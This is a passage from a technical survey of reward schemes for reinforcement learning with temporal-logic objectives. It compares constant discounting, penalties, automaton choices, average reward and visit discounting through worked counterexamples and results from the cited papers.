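The result holds beyond these particular numbers. Let the certain loop have period k ≥ 2 and start d ≥ 1 steps late. The order inverts when p(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) > γ^d. The bracket is at least 1 + γ and the right side is at most γ, so the condition is hardest to meet when k = 2 and d = 1. Whenever p is at least 1/2, the gamble ranks above every such loop at every γ.

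For smaller p, the values of γ that work can lie in a range away from both 0 and 1. With k = 10, d = 1 and p = 0.2, the policies are ranked correctly only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.75. Below that range the delay inverts the ranking, and above it the gaps do. If a designer gets the wrong policy at γ = 0.9 and again at γ = 0.99, trying 0.999 moves further from the range that works.

An even simpler case has no late start built into the map. Suppose a policy reaches an accepting state with probability q at every step, independently of what happened before, and a miss does no harm. A robot arm that keeps trying to place parts, and drops some back into the bin, behaves roughly like this. The policy reaches accepting states infinitely often with probability one. Its expected reward is q at every step from step 1, so its return is qγ/(1−γ). A gamble that succeeds with probability p, and then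 accepts at every step, has return pγ/(1−γ). The discount factor cancels when the two are compared, so if p > q, for example p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the reward wrongly ranks the gamble first for every γ.

In the previous section, Alur and colleagues fixed γ and then built an environment in which it fails. This example goes further because every discount factor fails in the same small environment. Tuning γ would therefore not help, even with perfect knowledge of the environment. The reward itself has to change, for instance by discounting only at accepting visits.

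### What the original proposal claimed

Hasanbeig and colleagues proved two theorems about their 2018 reward. The first is that if a satisfying policy exists, the policy with the highest expected return is a satisfying one. The second is that if the environment allows the formula to be satisfied at all, the policy with the highest expected return also maximises the probability of satisfying it. Neither theorem puts a condition on γ.

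The main idea behind the first theorem is sound. Its proof relies on there always being some γ at which runs that collect reward forever are worth more than runs that stop collecting it. This works for γ close enough to one, because a policy counts as "satisfying" if its satisfaction probability is above zero. As γ approaches one, the normalised value of a policy tends to a positive number if its satisfaction probability is above zero, and to zero otherwise. But the required γ depends on the environment. At γ = 0.9, the value used in the paper's experiments, the loop with a 1% risk at every step ranks above the certain loop, even though the risky loop's satisfaction probability is zero.

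The second theorem is false. Its proof starts from the correct fact that discounting future rewards is equivalent to ending the run at random. It then concludes that the discounted return equals a positive constant c times the undiscounted value of a single reward of 1, received when the agent reaches a part of the product where it can go on satisfying the formula forever. That undiscounted value is the satisfaction probability, so maximising the discounted return would also maximise the satisfaction probability.

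The conclusion requires c to be the same for every policy, but c depends on how early and how often a policy visits accepting states. In the four-cell environment at γ = 0.9, c is 4.74 for *careful* and 9 for *gamble*. With p = 0.9, *careful* satisfies the goal with probability 1 and has a return of 4.74, while *gamble* satisfies it with probability 0.9 and has a return of 8.1.

### How the refutation reached it

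Example 2 refutes the second theorem, though in October 2018 Hahn and colleagues directed it at an earlier method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2014), not at Hasanbeig's paper. The earlier method rewards an agent for good transitions of a different kind of automaton and penalises it for bad ones. No transition in Example 2 carries a penalty, so the method reduces to a positive reward at each accepting transition.

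The direct criticism came two years later, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) by Hahn, Perez and colleagues. They call a reward faithful if maximising it also maximises the satisfaction probability. A 2019 conference paper by Hasanbeig and a larger group of co-authors still used a constant discount factor. Hahn and colleagues describe that approach as "not technically correct", though they write that it usually works and gives good results in practice. They offer no new proof and refer to their own earlier paper and to Bozkurt and colleagues.

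Their experiments support both remarks. They trained agents by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, on eleven test problems with four kinds of reward. One kind, which they call "simple reward", gives 1 at each accepting transition. One of the problems was Example 2 with p = 0.9, and the discount factor was 0.99999 throughout. For each problem and reward, they tried many training settings, kept those whose estimated return was close to the highest found, and reported the fastest. With simple reward, the policy from that setting came within 1% of the best possible satisfaction probability on all eleven problems, although on ten of them training took longer than with the other three rewards.

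On Example 2, the agent learned the certain policy, although the risky policy has the higher return, about 90,000 against 50,000. A learner that had maximised the reward would have chosen the risky policy. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning had not converged. They suggest that, with a discount factor so close to one, simple reward needs more training than the others to reach its much larger values. The agent behaved correctly because it had not finished learning, and longer training could have made it fail one run in ten.

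In 2024, Abate, a co-author of the 2018 paper, wrote *DeepLTL* with Jackermeier. *DeepLTL* again gives the agent 1 at each accepting visit and discounts every step, but it claims less than the 2018 paper, stating that the resulting policies "are not guaranteed to be probability-optimal". It points readers who care most about satisfaction probability to the method of Voloshin and colleagues, which does not discount the steps between accepting visits.

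## Penalties, other automata and average reward: what each one changes

A designer who meets a frequency inversion can try several repairs before changing the discounting. The obvious one is to penalize failure. Under the constant-discount scheme, a step in a trap earns 0, the same as a step on the way to the next visit to g, so an agent that falls into a trap only misses out on later rewards.

### A penalty for every step in the trap

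Keep the reward of 1 in accepting states and let every step in a trap earn −c. In the two-loop example the certain policy never meets the penalty, so its return stays at γ/(1−γ²). An unlucky gamble enters the trap at step 1 and never leaves, so the return of the gamble falls to

(p − (1−p)c) · γ/(1−γ).

The certain loop ranks first when

c > (p − 1/(1+γ)) / (1−p).

As γ approaches one, the right-hand side rises towards (p − 1/2)/(1−p), so a penalty of that size is enough at every γ below one. For p = 0.9, this penalty is 4. At γ = 0.95, it lowers the gamble's return from 17.1 to 9.5, below the certain loop's 9.7.

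For p = 0.99 the penalty has to be 49, and for p = 0.999 it has to be 499. The required penalty grows without limit as the gamble gets safer. With any fixed penalty c and a γ close to one, the agent still takes every gamble that fails with probability below 1/(2(1+c)). With a penalty of 1,000, it will still accept a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 on a task it could always complete. Some designers will be happy with that, but the penalty does not guarantee that the agent completes the task.

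The penalty also has to continue after the agent enters a trap. Many training set-ups end the episode at that point, so the penalty applies only once. To have the same effect, a single penalty must be 1/(1−γ) times as large as the repeated one. For p = 0.9, the single penalty must be about 77 at γ = 0.95, 398 at γ = 0.99 and 3,998 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ without increasing a one-off penalty therefore makes the penalty less effective.

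### The opposite error

If the certain loop is removed, the agent can either gamble with a 50% chance of success or idle in the unlabelled start cell forever. Idling never visits b, so it never leads to a trap, but it never visits g either, so it fails the formula with probability one. The gamble is better, but with a penalty of 4 it earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5·4 = −1.5 per step from step 1 on, while idling earns 0, so the agent idles.

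In general the gamble beats idling only if c is below p/(1−p). Together with the earlier condition, this gives a range of workable penalties for each p:

| p | Enough to protect the certain two-step loop at every γ | Must stay below this, or the agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 99 |

The ranges of suitable penalties for p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 do not overlap. With a penalty of 4, an agent rejects a gamble with a 79% chance of success even when the only alternative is certain failure. If γ is near one, the same agent accepts a gamble with a 91% chance of success when it could have certain success instead. A designer who knows p can pick a penalty in the right range, but learning is meant for problems where p is unknown.

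Longer patrols narrow the range. If the certain loop takes k steps, the lower limit near γ = 1 becomes (p − 1/k)/(1−p). For p = 0.9 and k = 10, this is 8, just under the upper limit of 9.

Penalising idling as well as the trap restores the ranking that held with no penalty. If every step outside the accepting states earns −c, each reward is (1+c) times the unpenalised reward, minus c, so every policy's return changes in the same way. A penalty changes the ranking only if it makes the trap worse than waiting, and that same difference makes the agent too timid when waiting is all it can safely do.

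### Rabin automata and their built-in penalties

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, based their penalties on a deterministic Rabin automaton, a type that can express any LTL formula. It has one or more pairs (G, B) of sets of good and bad states, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often.

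Each pair becomes a separate learning problem, with a positive reward in G, a negative one in B and 0 elsewhere. The designer trains one policy per pair, then checks each policy's closed sets to see whether it is certain. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if a certain policy exists, then there is some pair for which any algorithm that maximises the return will find a certain policy, provided γ and the penalty are large enough.

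Whether a trap carries a penalty depends on how the designer defines B. For the patrol formula, the trap contains no good state and the agent can never leave it, so B can be empty without changing which runs the automaton accepts. B is empty in Hahn and colleagues' Example 2, where the theorem fails. With the trap in B, a large enough penalty exists for each p, as calculated above, but the theorem doesn't give its size. Sadigh and colleagues used rewards of +500 and −500 with γ = 0.98 on a 5×5 grid where an agent had to keep visiting two regions and avoid a third. In the two-loop example, those settings would rank the gamble first for every p above about 0.753.

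A second problem appears when there are two pairs, and no penalty fixes it. Hahn and colleagues show this in their Example 1, which uses a two-by-two grid. The action *rest* keeps the agent where it is, and *go* moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1−p. The start cell's row neighbour is labelled g₀, its column neighbour g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell b, for bad. The formula (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G¬b, where ∨ means "or", requires the agent to settle in either good cell and never enter the bad one.

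A certain policy is easy to find. The agent takes *go* once and then rests wherever it lands.

The reward for the first pair cannot lead to this policy. It counts visits to g₀ as good and must count all others as bad, because a run that keeps leaving g₀ does not satisfy FG g₀. An agent that lands on g₁ and rests there is therefore penalized at every step, as if it were in a trap. It does better by taking *go* again, which returns it to the start with probability 1−p and sends it to the bad cell with probability p. Its chance V of settling on g₀ satisfies V = p + (1−p)²V, so V = 1/(2−p). For the second pair, the same calculation gives 1/(1+p). At p = 1/2 both are 2/3, so each trained policy fails one run in three on a task that can be completed with certainty. A larger penalty makes no difference, because it also applies to resting at g₁.

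The error in the proof is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proof in their appendix. According to this proposition, a policy is certain only if a single pair fits every closed set in which its runs can end. The certain policy here has two such sets, and each needs a different pair.

This failure is one reason the field moved to Büchi automata. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton lets the agent wait until it has landed before guessing which label it will see forever, so a single reward covers both outcomes. Hahn, Perez and colleagues describe the direct translations from Rabin automata as failures that suitable Büchi automata can repair, in *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) instead keeps a single Rabin pair and avoids negative rewards by discounting more heavily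 in the bad states, so that each bad visit shrinks the value of later rewards.

Moving to a Büchi automaton does nothing about frequency, though, as Example 2 showed.

### An automaton that accepts once per window

The same formula has many automata, and they need not accept at the same moments. The automaton for the patrol formula in the first section accepts at every visit to g. The one below divides time into windows of two steps and accepts at the end of each window in which g occurred at least once:

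| Current state | Next label has neither g nor b | Next label has g but not b | Next label has b |
|---|---|---|---|
| miss (initial) | open | seen | trap |
| full (accepting) | open | seen | trap |
| open | miss | full | trap |
| seen | full | full | trap |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

In both "open" and "seen" the automaton is halfway through a window, but only "seen" means that the window has already contained a g. A run visits g infinitely often exactly when infinitely many windows contain a g, so this automaton accepts the same runs as the old one.

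The rewards are different. The certain loop visits g at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which puts one g in each window, and the agent earns its reward at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The lucky gambler sees g at every step and earns its reward at the same times. The returns are therefore

- certain: γ²/(1−γ²)
- risky: pγ²/(1−γ²)

For every γ, the gamble's return is p times the certain loop's, which is also the ratio of their satisfaction probabilities. At γ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the certain loop returns 9.3 and the gamble 8.3. The inversion is gone, although the discounting and the rewards of 1 and 0 are unchanged.

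The window also corrects the ranking of the loop that makes its first visit at step 2 instead of step 1. With the old automaton and p of at least 1/2, that loop ranked below the gamble at every discount factor. With the window, both policies earn their first reward at step 2. The robot arm that reaches an accepting state with probability q = 0.8 at each step fills a two-step window with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so it now ranks above every gamble with p below 0.96, at any γ.

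The problem returns if the certain policy's loop has period 4. With visits at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, every second window is empty, and the policy's return is γ²/(1−γ⁴). The risky policy then ranks higher when p(1+γ²) > 1. This is the earlier condition with γ² in place of γ, and for p = 0.9 it holds for every γ above 1/3. A loop of period 3 leaves one window in three empty, so the order still inverts for γ near 1 if p exceeds 2/3.

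A wider window helps with longer patrols. A window of w steps needs 2w states plus the trap, and it gives equal rewards to all policies that never go more than w steps without a visit. The designer therefore again needs knowledge about the environment, in this case an upper limit on the gaps between visits. Too wide a window makes the reward late and small. With w = 100, the agent receives no reward before step 100, and at γ = 0.95 a reward at that step is worth 0.006. A short delay can also cause a large loss. At w = 10 and γ = 0.95, a loop that is certain to succeed but first reaches g at step 11 instead of step 10 loses 40% of its return and ranks below any gamble with p above 0.6 that fills the first window.

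Two translation tools may produce different automata for the same formula. Under the constant-discount scheme, the choice of tool can then determine whether the agent chooses the risky policy, even though both automata are correct.

### Average reward with a memory of the map

Plain average reward also favours frequent visits. The window suggests that we could fix this by rewarding the agent at every step of a loop that satisfies the formula, including the steps between visits. All successful loops would then have the same average reward.

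The difficulty is knowing which steps belong to such a loop. Under the standard set by Alur and colleagues, the designer may use the states, actions, labels and formula to construct the reward, but not the transition probabilities, and the reward must have the right optimal policies whatever those probabilities are. Alur and colleagues left open whether average rewards could meet this standard. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that average rewards can, provided that a reward machine supplies enough memory.

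They first showed that the reward needs memory. In one example, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car driving on the same road forever, as does a run in which it never refuels. If the reward depends only on the current move, both runs have the same average reward, so no such reward can distinguish them, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

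The automaton's state would be enough memory for the petrol station example. A second example, close to the two-loop one, is more awkward. The agent has to visit marked places infinitely often. With probability p₁, action *a* takes it to a marked place where it can remain; otherwise the run is lost. With probability p₂, action *b* leaves it at the start; otherwise it takes the agent through another marked place and back. Suppose some reward without memory works for all values of p₁ and p₂.

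1. Set both probabilities to 1. Now *a* always succeeds, and *b* leaves the agent standing still forever. So the reward for remaining at the marked place must be higher than the reward for standing still.
2. Lower both probabilities very slightly. Now *a* sometimes fails. An agent that always chooses *b* rarely makes the trip, but it makes the trip infinitely often, so it is certain to succeed.
3. The average rewards have barely moved, so *a* still ranks first, and that is now the wrong order.

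The argument still holds if the reward also depends on the automaton's state, because the automaton stays in the same state in both versions while the agent stands still. The reward machine has to record whether *b* can ever lead to the marked place, since that is how the two versions differ.

Le and colleagues start with a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The construction then goes as follows:

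1. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
2. Find closed loops in it: sets of pairs with one prescribed action for each pair, such that an agent following these actions stays in the set, keeps visiting all of it and satisfies the formula.
3. Give a reward of 1 at every step in such a set, at accepting and other states alike.
4. If the agent is in one of the sets and takes an action other than the prescribed one, give 0 from then on.

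Without the last rule, an agent could collect full reward by standing still at a pair from which a good loop is available and never following the loop.

Every run now has an average reward of either 0 or 1, and a policy's average reward can't exceed its satisfaction probability. For any policy π, there is also a policy π′ whose average reward is at least π's satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and a policy within ε of the first is also within ε of the second. The ε guarantee is useful because learners seldom find exact optima.

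If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition that has occurred and computes the loops from this record. A newly discovered transition cancels an earlier penalty for leaving a loop. In the four-cell environment, an agent that always takes *careful* completes its loop after two steps and then earns 1 at every step. An agent that gambles and wins discovers after two steps that it can stay in cell 2, and then also earns 1 at every step. The average rewards of the careful and gambling policies are 1 and p, equal to their satisfaction probabilities.

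With ordinary discounting, the certain policy's return is γ²/(1−γ) and the gamble's is pγ²/(1−γ), so the ranking is right at every γ. If the certain loop took ten steps, its reward would start at step 10, and the gamble would rank first for p = 0.9 whenever γ is below 0.9^(1/8) ≈ 0.987. With this machine, the ranking can still be wrong because a reward starts later, but no longer because it comes less often, and a higher γ corrects the error.

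Le and colleagues use this in their learning method, which solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k, reducing the permitted error and the chance of failure as k grows. With probability one, the policies are optimal from some round onwards. Nobody can tell when that round has come, and no algorithm can guarantee reaching it within a known time, since Alur and colleagues had already ruled out such guarantees for LTL and average rewards.

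The larger drawback is the memory. A designer who knows the possible transitions needs a machine about as large as the automaton. The general version needs a state for each possible record, and the number of records is exponential in the number of transitions. The four-cell environment has 60 conceivable transitions in its product, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible records, more than 10¹⁸. A program only has to store the current record, but the learner must treat the same pair with two different records as two different states. Le and colleagues report no experiments, and the general version seems unlikely to run on anything but tiny maps.

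The machine also has to read the environment's states and actions. Alur and colleagues proved that a machine that reads only labels is not enough, even with average reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* goes further and calls reward machines in general less expressive than LTL, because they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences. That is fair for a finite machine alone, but Le and colleagues' construction adds that ability by averaging the reward over an infinite run.

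### Average reward where no mistake is final

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues give a translation that does run on ordinary hardware. They keep the plain reward of 1 at each accepting transition and restrict the tasks and environments instead.

The formula must be an absolute liveness formula, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so when any finite beginning is added. F goal, GF g and FG g all qualify. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these two conditions the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can succeed at all can always get back to a state from which it succeeds.

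The product may still contain dead ends caused by the automaton. For (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), the automaton has to guess which half will hold, and a wrong guess leaves it stuck. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and incurs a penalty. With a large enough penalty, the policy with the highest average reward resets only finitely often and satisfies the formula with probability one, if any policy can. The penalty required depends on the lowest long-run reset rate among policies that keep resetting, which varies with the environment.

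A frequency inversion cannot occur here because the conditions exclude the gamble. The patrol formula GF g ∧ G¬b is not an absolute liveness formula, since a single b at the beginning makes it false. Without G¬b, an agent that loses the gamble in the four-cell environment walks back from cell 3 and gambles again until it wins, so gambling also satisfies GF g with probability 1. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a designer can turn any formula φ into an absolute liveness formula by writing F φ. For the patrol task, the result is equivalent to GF g ∧ FG¬b, which permits any finite number of visits to b. That may be acceptable if b is a coffee table, but it changes the task if b is a staircase.

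Their experiments instead test whether an agent can learn in one unbroken run, without being reset to the start. They compared their method with those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, which discount mainly or only at accepting visits. For each method and test problem, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many of the problems, neither older method produced a successful policy with any of the 200 combinations. On every problem, the new method reached probability one with some combinations, though far from all of them.

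When the older methods could restart regularly, and the researchers tuned all three by hand, the differences were small and went both ways:

| Test problem | Pairs in the product | Average reward, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.02 s |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
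| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten problems and the slowest on three others, including the two largest. A reset cost of 1 was enough on eight of the ten, but "doublegrid" needed 2 and "adverse" needed 150, so this method too has a parameter that depends on the environment.

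Kazemi and colleagues also let the designer add a second reward, which the agent maximises only among policies that satisfy the formula. In their smallest example, the agent must visit one state infinitely often but earns the second reward only by staying in another. Spending k steps in the second state between visits to the first gives an average reward of k/(k+2), which approaches 1 as k grows and still satisfies the formula for any finite k. The learned policy reached an average of 0.999.

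## Discounting at accepting visits instead of at every step

Penalties must be the right size, window automata need a limit on the gaps between visits, and average-reward machines need a very large memory. A simpler repair keeps the original automaton and the reward in accepting states, and changes only the discounting. It discounts future rewards each time the agent visits an accepting state but not between visits, so late starts and long gaps do not reduce the total discounted reward.

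### A random end at each accepting visit

The idea first appeared in a different form. In the 2018 paper that contains the two-loop counterexample, Hahn and colleagues replaced the goal "visit accepting states infinitely often" with the goal "reach one particular state". Their construction has a parameter ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1:

1. Add a new end state to the product, which the agent can never leave.
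2. At every accepting transition, send the agent to the end state with probability 1−ζ. Otherwise the transition leads where it led before.
3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching the end state and nothing for anything else, with no discounting.

A policy's value is then its probability of reaching the end state. At each accepting visit, the run continues with probability ζ and otherwise moves to the end state. A run that would make exactly n accepting visits therefore reaches the end state with probability 1−ζⁿ. At ζ = 0.9, a run that would make three accepting visits and then enter a trap reaches it with probability 0.271. A run that would keep making accepting visits forever reaches the end state with probability one, because ζⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows.

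In the two-loop example, the certain policy keeps visiting accepting states, so its value is 1. The gamble does the same with probability p and otherwise never visits one, so its value is p. These values equal the satisfaction probabilities for every ζ. The certain loop takes two steps per visit and the successful gamble takes only one, but this difference doesn't affect the values.

The designer removes the end state after training, and the agent follows the learned policy on the original product. Hahn and colleagues tried the construction on 21 small models and compared the learned probabilities with those from a model checker, a program that computes exact satisfaction probabilities from a full description of the environment. The probabilities agreed on all 21 models, including Example 2, where the constant-discount scheme ranks the gamble higher, and Example 1, where rewards based on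 Rabin pairs fail.

### The same values without the random end

The drawback is that the learner receives no reward until it reaches the end state. At ζ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to satisfy the goal makes 100 accepting visits on average before reaching that state, which takes 199 steps in the two-step loop.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, removed the delay in two steps. They first replaced the single reward at the end state with a reward of 1 at each accepting visit, including the one that ends the run. If the policy leads to an (i+1)-th accepting visit, the run makes that visit only if it continues after each of the first i coin tosses, which happens with probability ζ^i. They could therefore drop the coin and give a reward of ζ^i at the (i+1)-th accepting visit, with the same expected total.

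A run with n accepting visits now collects

1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζ^(n−1) = (1−ζⁿ)/(1−ζ).

This is 1/(1−ζ) times the probability of reaching the end state in the original construction, so both versions rank all policies the same way. (One sentence of the paper's Theorem 2 inverts this factor, but the equation below it is correct.) Multiplying by 1−ζ normalises the value to between 0 and 1.

Hahn and colleagues call this reward ζ-biased. Voloshin and colleagues later proposed the same reward, called it eventual discounting, and wrote γ for the parameter. We call it visit discounting and keep ζ, so that γ always means a discount on time steps.

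The agent doesn't have to count its visits. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus a discount times the estimated value of the next state. With visit discounting, that discount is ζ at an accepting visit and 1 at every other step. The end-state version needs no change to the learner, since the coin is part of the simulated environment, but its random endings make the returns noisier.

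Both versions come with Mungojerrie, a program for testing reward schemes on finite models (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, *Mungojerrie*, 2021). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses the same program and calls the schemes Zeta-reach, Zeta-acc and Zeta-discount. Zeta-reach is the reward at the end state, and the other two come from the Mungojerrie group's later work on rewards at accepting visits.

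### Why a certain policy always ranks first

Let N be the number of accepting visits in a run, which may be infinite. Under visit discounting, the normalised value of a policy is the average of 1−ζ^N over its runs, where ζ^N counts as 0 if N is infinite.

If a policy is certain to satisfy the goal, N is infinite with probability one, so the value is exactly 1. Under a risky policy, N is finite with positive probability. On each of those runs ζ^N is greater than zero, so the run contributes less than 1. No run contributes more than 1, so the average is below 1.

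A policy that is certain to satisfy the goal therefore earns the highest possible return, and every risky policy earns strictly less. This holds for every ζ strictly between 0 and 1, so no such ζ can rank a risky policy above a certain one. The argument holds however long the detour is and however often the visits occur. It also doesn't require a finite environment or memoryless policies, although Hahn and colleagues proved their version for memoryless policies on a finite product.

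The constant-discount scheme lacks this property because an agent earns the maximum return, 1/(1−γ), only if it is in an accepting state at every step. A policy that is certain to satisfy the goal but has gaps between its accepting visits earns less than that, so a risky policy can rank above it.

The table gives normalised values under both schemes for the examples from the earlier sections. The constant-discount scheme uses γ = 0.95, and visit discounting uses ζ = 0.95.

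| Certain policy against risky policy | Constant discount: certain | Constant discount: risky | Visit discounting: certain | Visit discounting: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step corridor against a gamble with p = 0.9 | 0.599 | 0.855 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two-step loop against a gamble with p = 0.9 | 0.487 | 0.855 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ten-step patrol against a gamble with p = 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.5 |
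| Robot arm with q = 0.8 against a gamble with p = 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two-step loop against a 1% risk at every step | 0.487 | 0.790 | 1 | 0.832 |

The constant-discount scheme gets all five rankings wrong, and visit discounting corrects them all. The robot arm is the most telling case because no γ could fix its ranking under the constant-discount scheme.

If an exact calculation after training shows that the best policy's normalised value is below the maximum of 1, then no policy in that environment is certain to satisfy the goal. Under the constant-discount scheme, a best value of 0.487 would not show whether any policy is certain to satisfy it.

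Learning experiments support visit discounting less than the proof does. Voloshin and colleagues trained agents on grids, in a continuous plane and in a simple driving simulator, and report that the final policies behaved as the formulas required. Every environment was deterministic except a small Pacman game with a partly random ghost, so the others offered no gamble of the kind considered here. The experiments also compared two ways of reusing training data, using the same reward for both.

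### Accepting visits on runs that fail

In the last row of the table, the policy with a 1% risk at every step fails with probability one, yet its value under visit discounting is 0.832. It makes 99 accepting visits on average before it falls into the trap, and each visit earns a reward.

These are transient accepting visits, which occur on runs that make only finitely many accepting visits. They can't make a risky policy rank above a certain one, but they can make it rank above a better risky policy.

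Suppose that the environment offers no certain policy. Policy X goes straight to a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.90. Policy Y first passes through ten cells labelled g and then takes a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.85. After a successful gamble, the agent can stay in a g cell forever, and a failed one leads to a trap. On a failed run, X has made no accepting visits and Y has made ten. Their normalised values are

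- X: 0.90
- Y: 0.85 + 0.15(1−ζ¹⁰) = 1 − 0.15ζ¹⁰

Y has the higher value when ζ¹⁰ is below 2/3, which means for every ζ below about 0.960.

| ζ | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.948 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| 0.97 | 0.900 | 0.889 |
| 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.851 |

At ζ = 0.95, a perfect learner chooses the policy that fails 15% of the time over the one that fails 10% of the time. This is not a ranking inversion in the sense used so far, because neither policy is certain, but the result for the designer is similar.

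More generally, let X succeed with probability p_X and make no transient visits, and let Y succeed with the lower probability p_Y after n transient visits. The ranking is wrong when

ζⁿ < (1−p_X)/(1−p_Y).

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two failure probabilities. If X fails 1% of the time and Y fails 15% of the time, any ζ above about 0.763 is enough for n = 10. As X becomes certain, the ratio and the required ζ both fall to zero, in line with the proof. But separating two policies that both rarely fail can still require a high ζ. With failure probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the ratio is 1/2 and ζ has to exceed 0.933 for the same n.

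Transient visits always raise a policy's value, so visit discounting never understates its satisfaction probability. For any one policy, the excess disappears as ζ approaches one, because ζⁿ approaches one for every finite n. On a finite product, there is therefore a threshold for ζ above which only policies with the highest satisfaction probability have the highest value, just as there was a threshold for γ in the delay inversion. Hahn and colleagues write that maximising the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability for every scheme in Mungojerrie except the Rabin-based one. If no certain policy exists, that is true only when ζ is high enough for the environment.

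With infinitely many policies to choose from, there may be no such ζ. Let the risk at every step be δ instead of 1%, and suppose that the agent can make δ as small as it likes, for instance by driving ever more slowly past a drop. For any δ above zero, the policy fails with probability one. Its value is

(1−δ)(1−ζ) / (1−(1−δ)ζ),

which tends to 1 as δ tends to zero. At ζ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001 it is already 0.990, more than the value of a policy that succeeds 98% of the time and makes no transient visits. Voloshin and colleagues discuss such policies under the heading "The bad news". They point out that a policy of this kind looks like the best one "until the heat death of the universe", and suspect that no reward can avoid the problem without strong assumptions about the environment.

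### When the learner cannot see the difference

Transient visits can also mislead a learner when a certain policy exists, because its value may be only slightly higher than a risky policy's. If the risky policy fails with probability 1−p after n accepting visits, the certain policy's value is higher by (1−p)ζⁿ, which is very small when ζ is low and n is large.

Hahn and colleagues tested this with a 41-state model called "deferred", in which the agent makes one choice between two chains of states. Action *a* leads into a chain with accepting transitions throughout, but the agent can make no more of them once it reaches the end. Action *b* leads into a chain with no accepting transitions, but at the end the agent can make them forever. So the satisfaction probability is 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*.

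They trained a Q-learning agent with the end-state version of the reward, using many values of ζ and five runs per value. Each run had 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low ζ, the agent rated both actions as equally good. Their program breaks ties at random, so the resulting policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ approached one, that probability jumped to 1 because the estimate for *a* had fallen clearly below the estimate for *b*. The estimate for *a* kept falling after the jump and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

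The lead can be very small. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, about half the number of states in the model, then the value of *a* is roughly 1−ζ²⁰. At ζ = 0.5 this is less than one part in a million below 1, a difference too small for a learner with noisy estimates to detect. At ζ = 0.9 the value is 0.878, and at ζ = 0.9999 it is 0.002.

The choice of automaton can cause the same problem. In another test, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the formula (FG x) ∨ (GF y), which a run satisfies if x holds at every step from some point on or if y holds infinitely often. The agent enters one of two long chains at random. In one chain it sees many x's at first and later only y's, and in the other the order is reversed. With the first automaton, the agent has to guess which half of the formula will come true, and a long early stretch of x's can lead it to commit to FG x too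 soon. After 2,000 episodes, most of the policies learned with this automaton succeeded with probability 0.5. With the second automaton, the agent reliably learned a policy that succeeds with probability 1.

### Ordinary discounting brings the inversion back

Training software often discounts every step by default. If a designer adds visit discounting but leaves the step discount γ in place, the proof that a policy certain to satisfy the goal ranks first no longer applies, because the time between visits matters again.

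In the two-loop example, we can again leave out the factor γ for the shared first step. From one visit to the next, the certain policy's reward shrinks by ζγ², because two steps pass. The lucky gambler's reward shrinks only by ζγ. The values, normalised by 1−ζ, are

- certain: (1−ζ)/(1−ζγ²)
- gamble: p(1−ζ)/(1−ζγ)

For p = 0.9 this gives:

| γ | ζ | Certain loop | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 0.9 |
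| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.826 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.452 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.835 | 0.819 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.334 | 0.450 |

With γ = ζ = 0.99, the gamble ranks first by a wide margin. Lowering ζ to 0.9 restores the right order, which is wrong at γ = 0.99 for every ζ above about 0.927. Raising γ to 0.999 while leaving ζ at 0.99 also restores the right order, but raising both to 0.999 does not.

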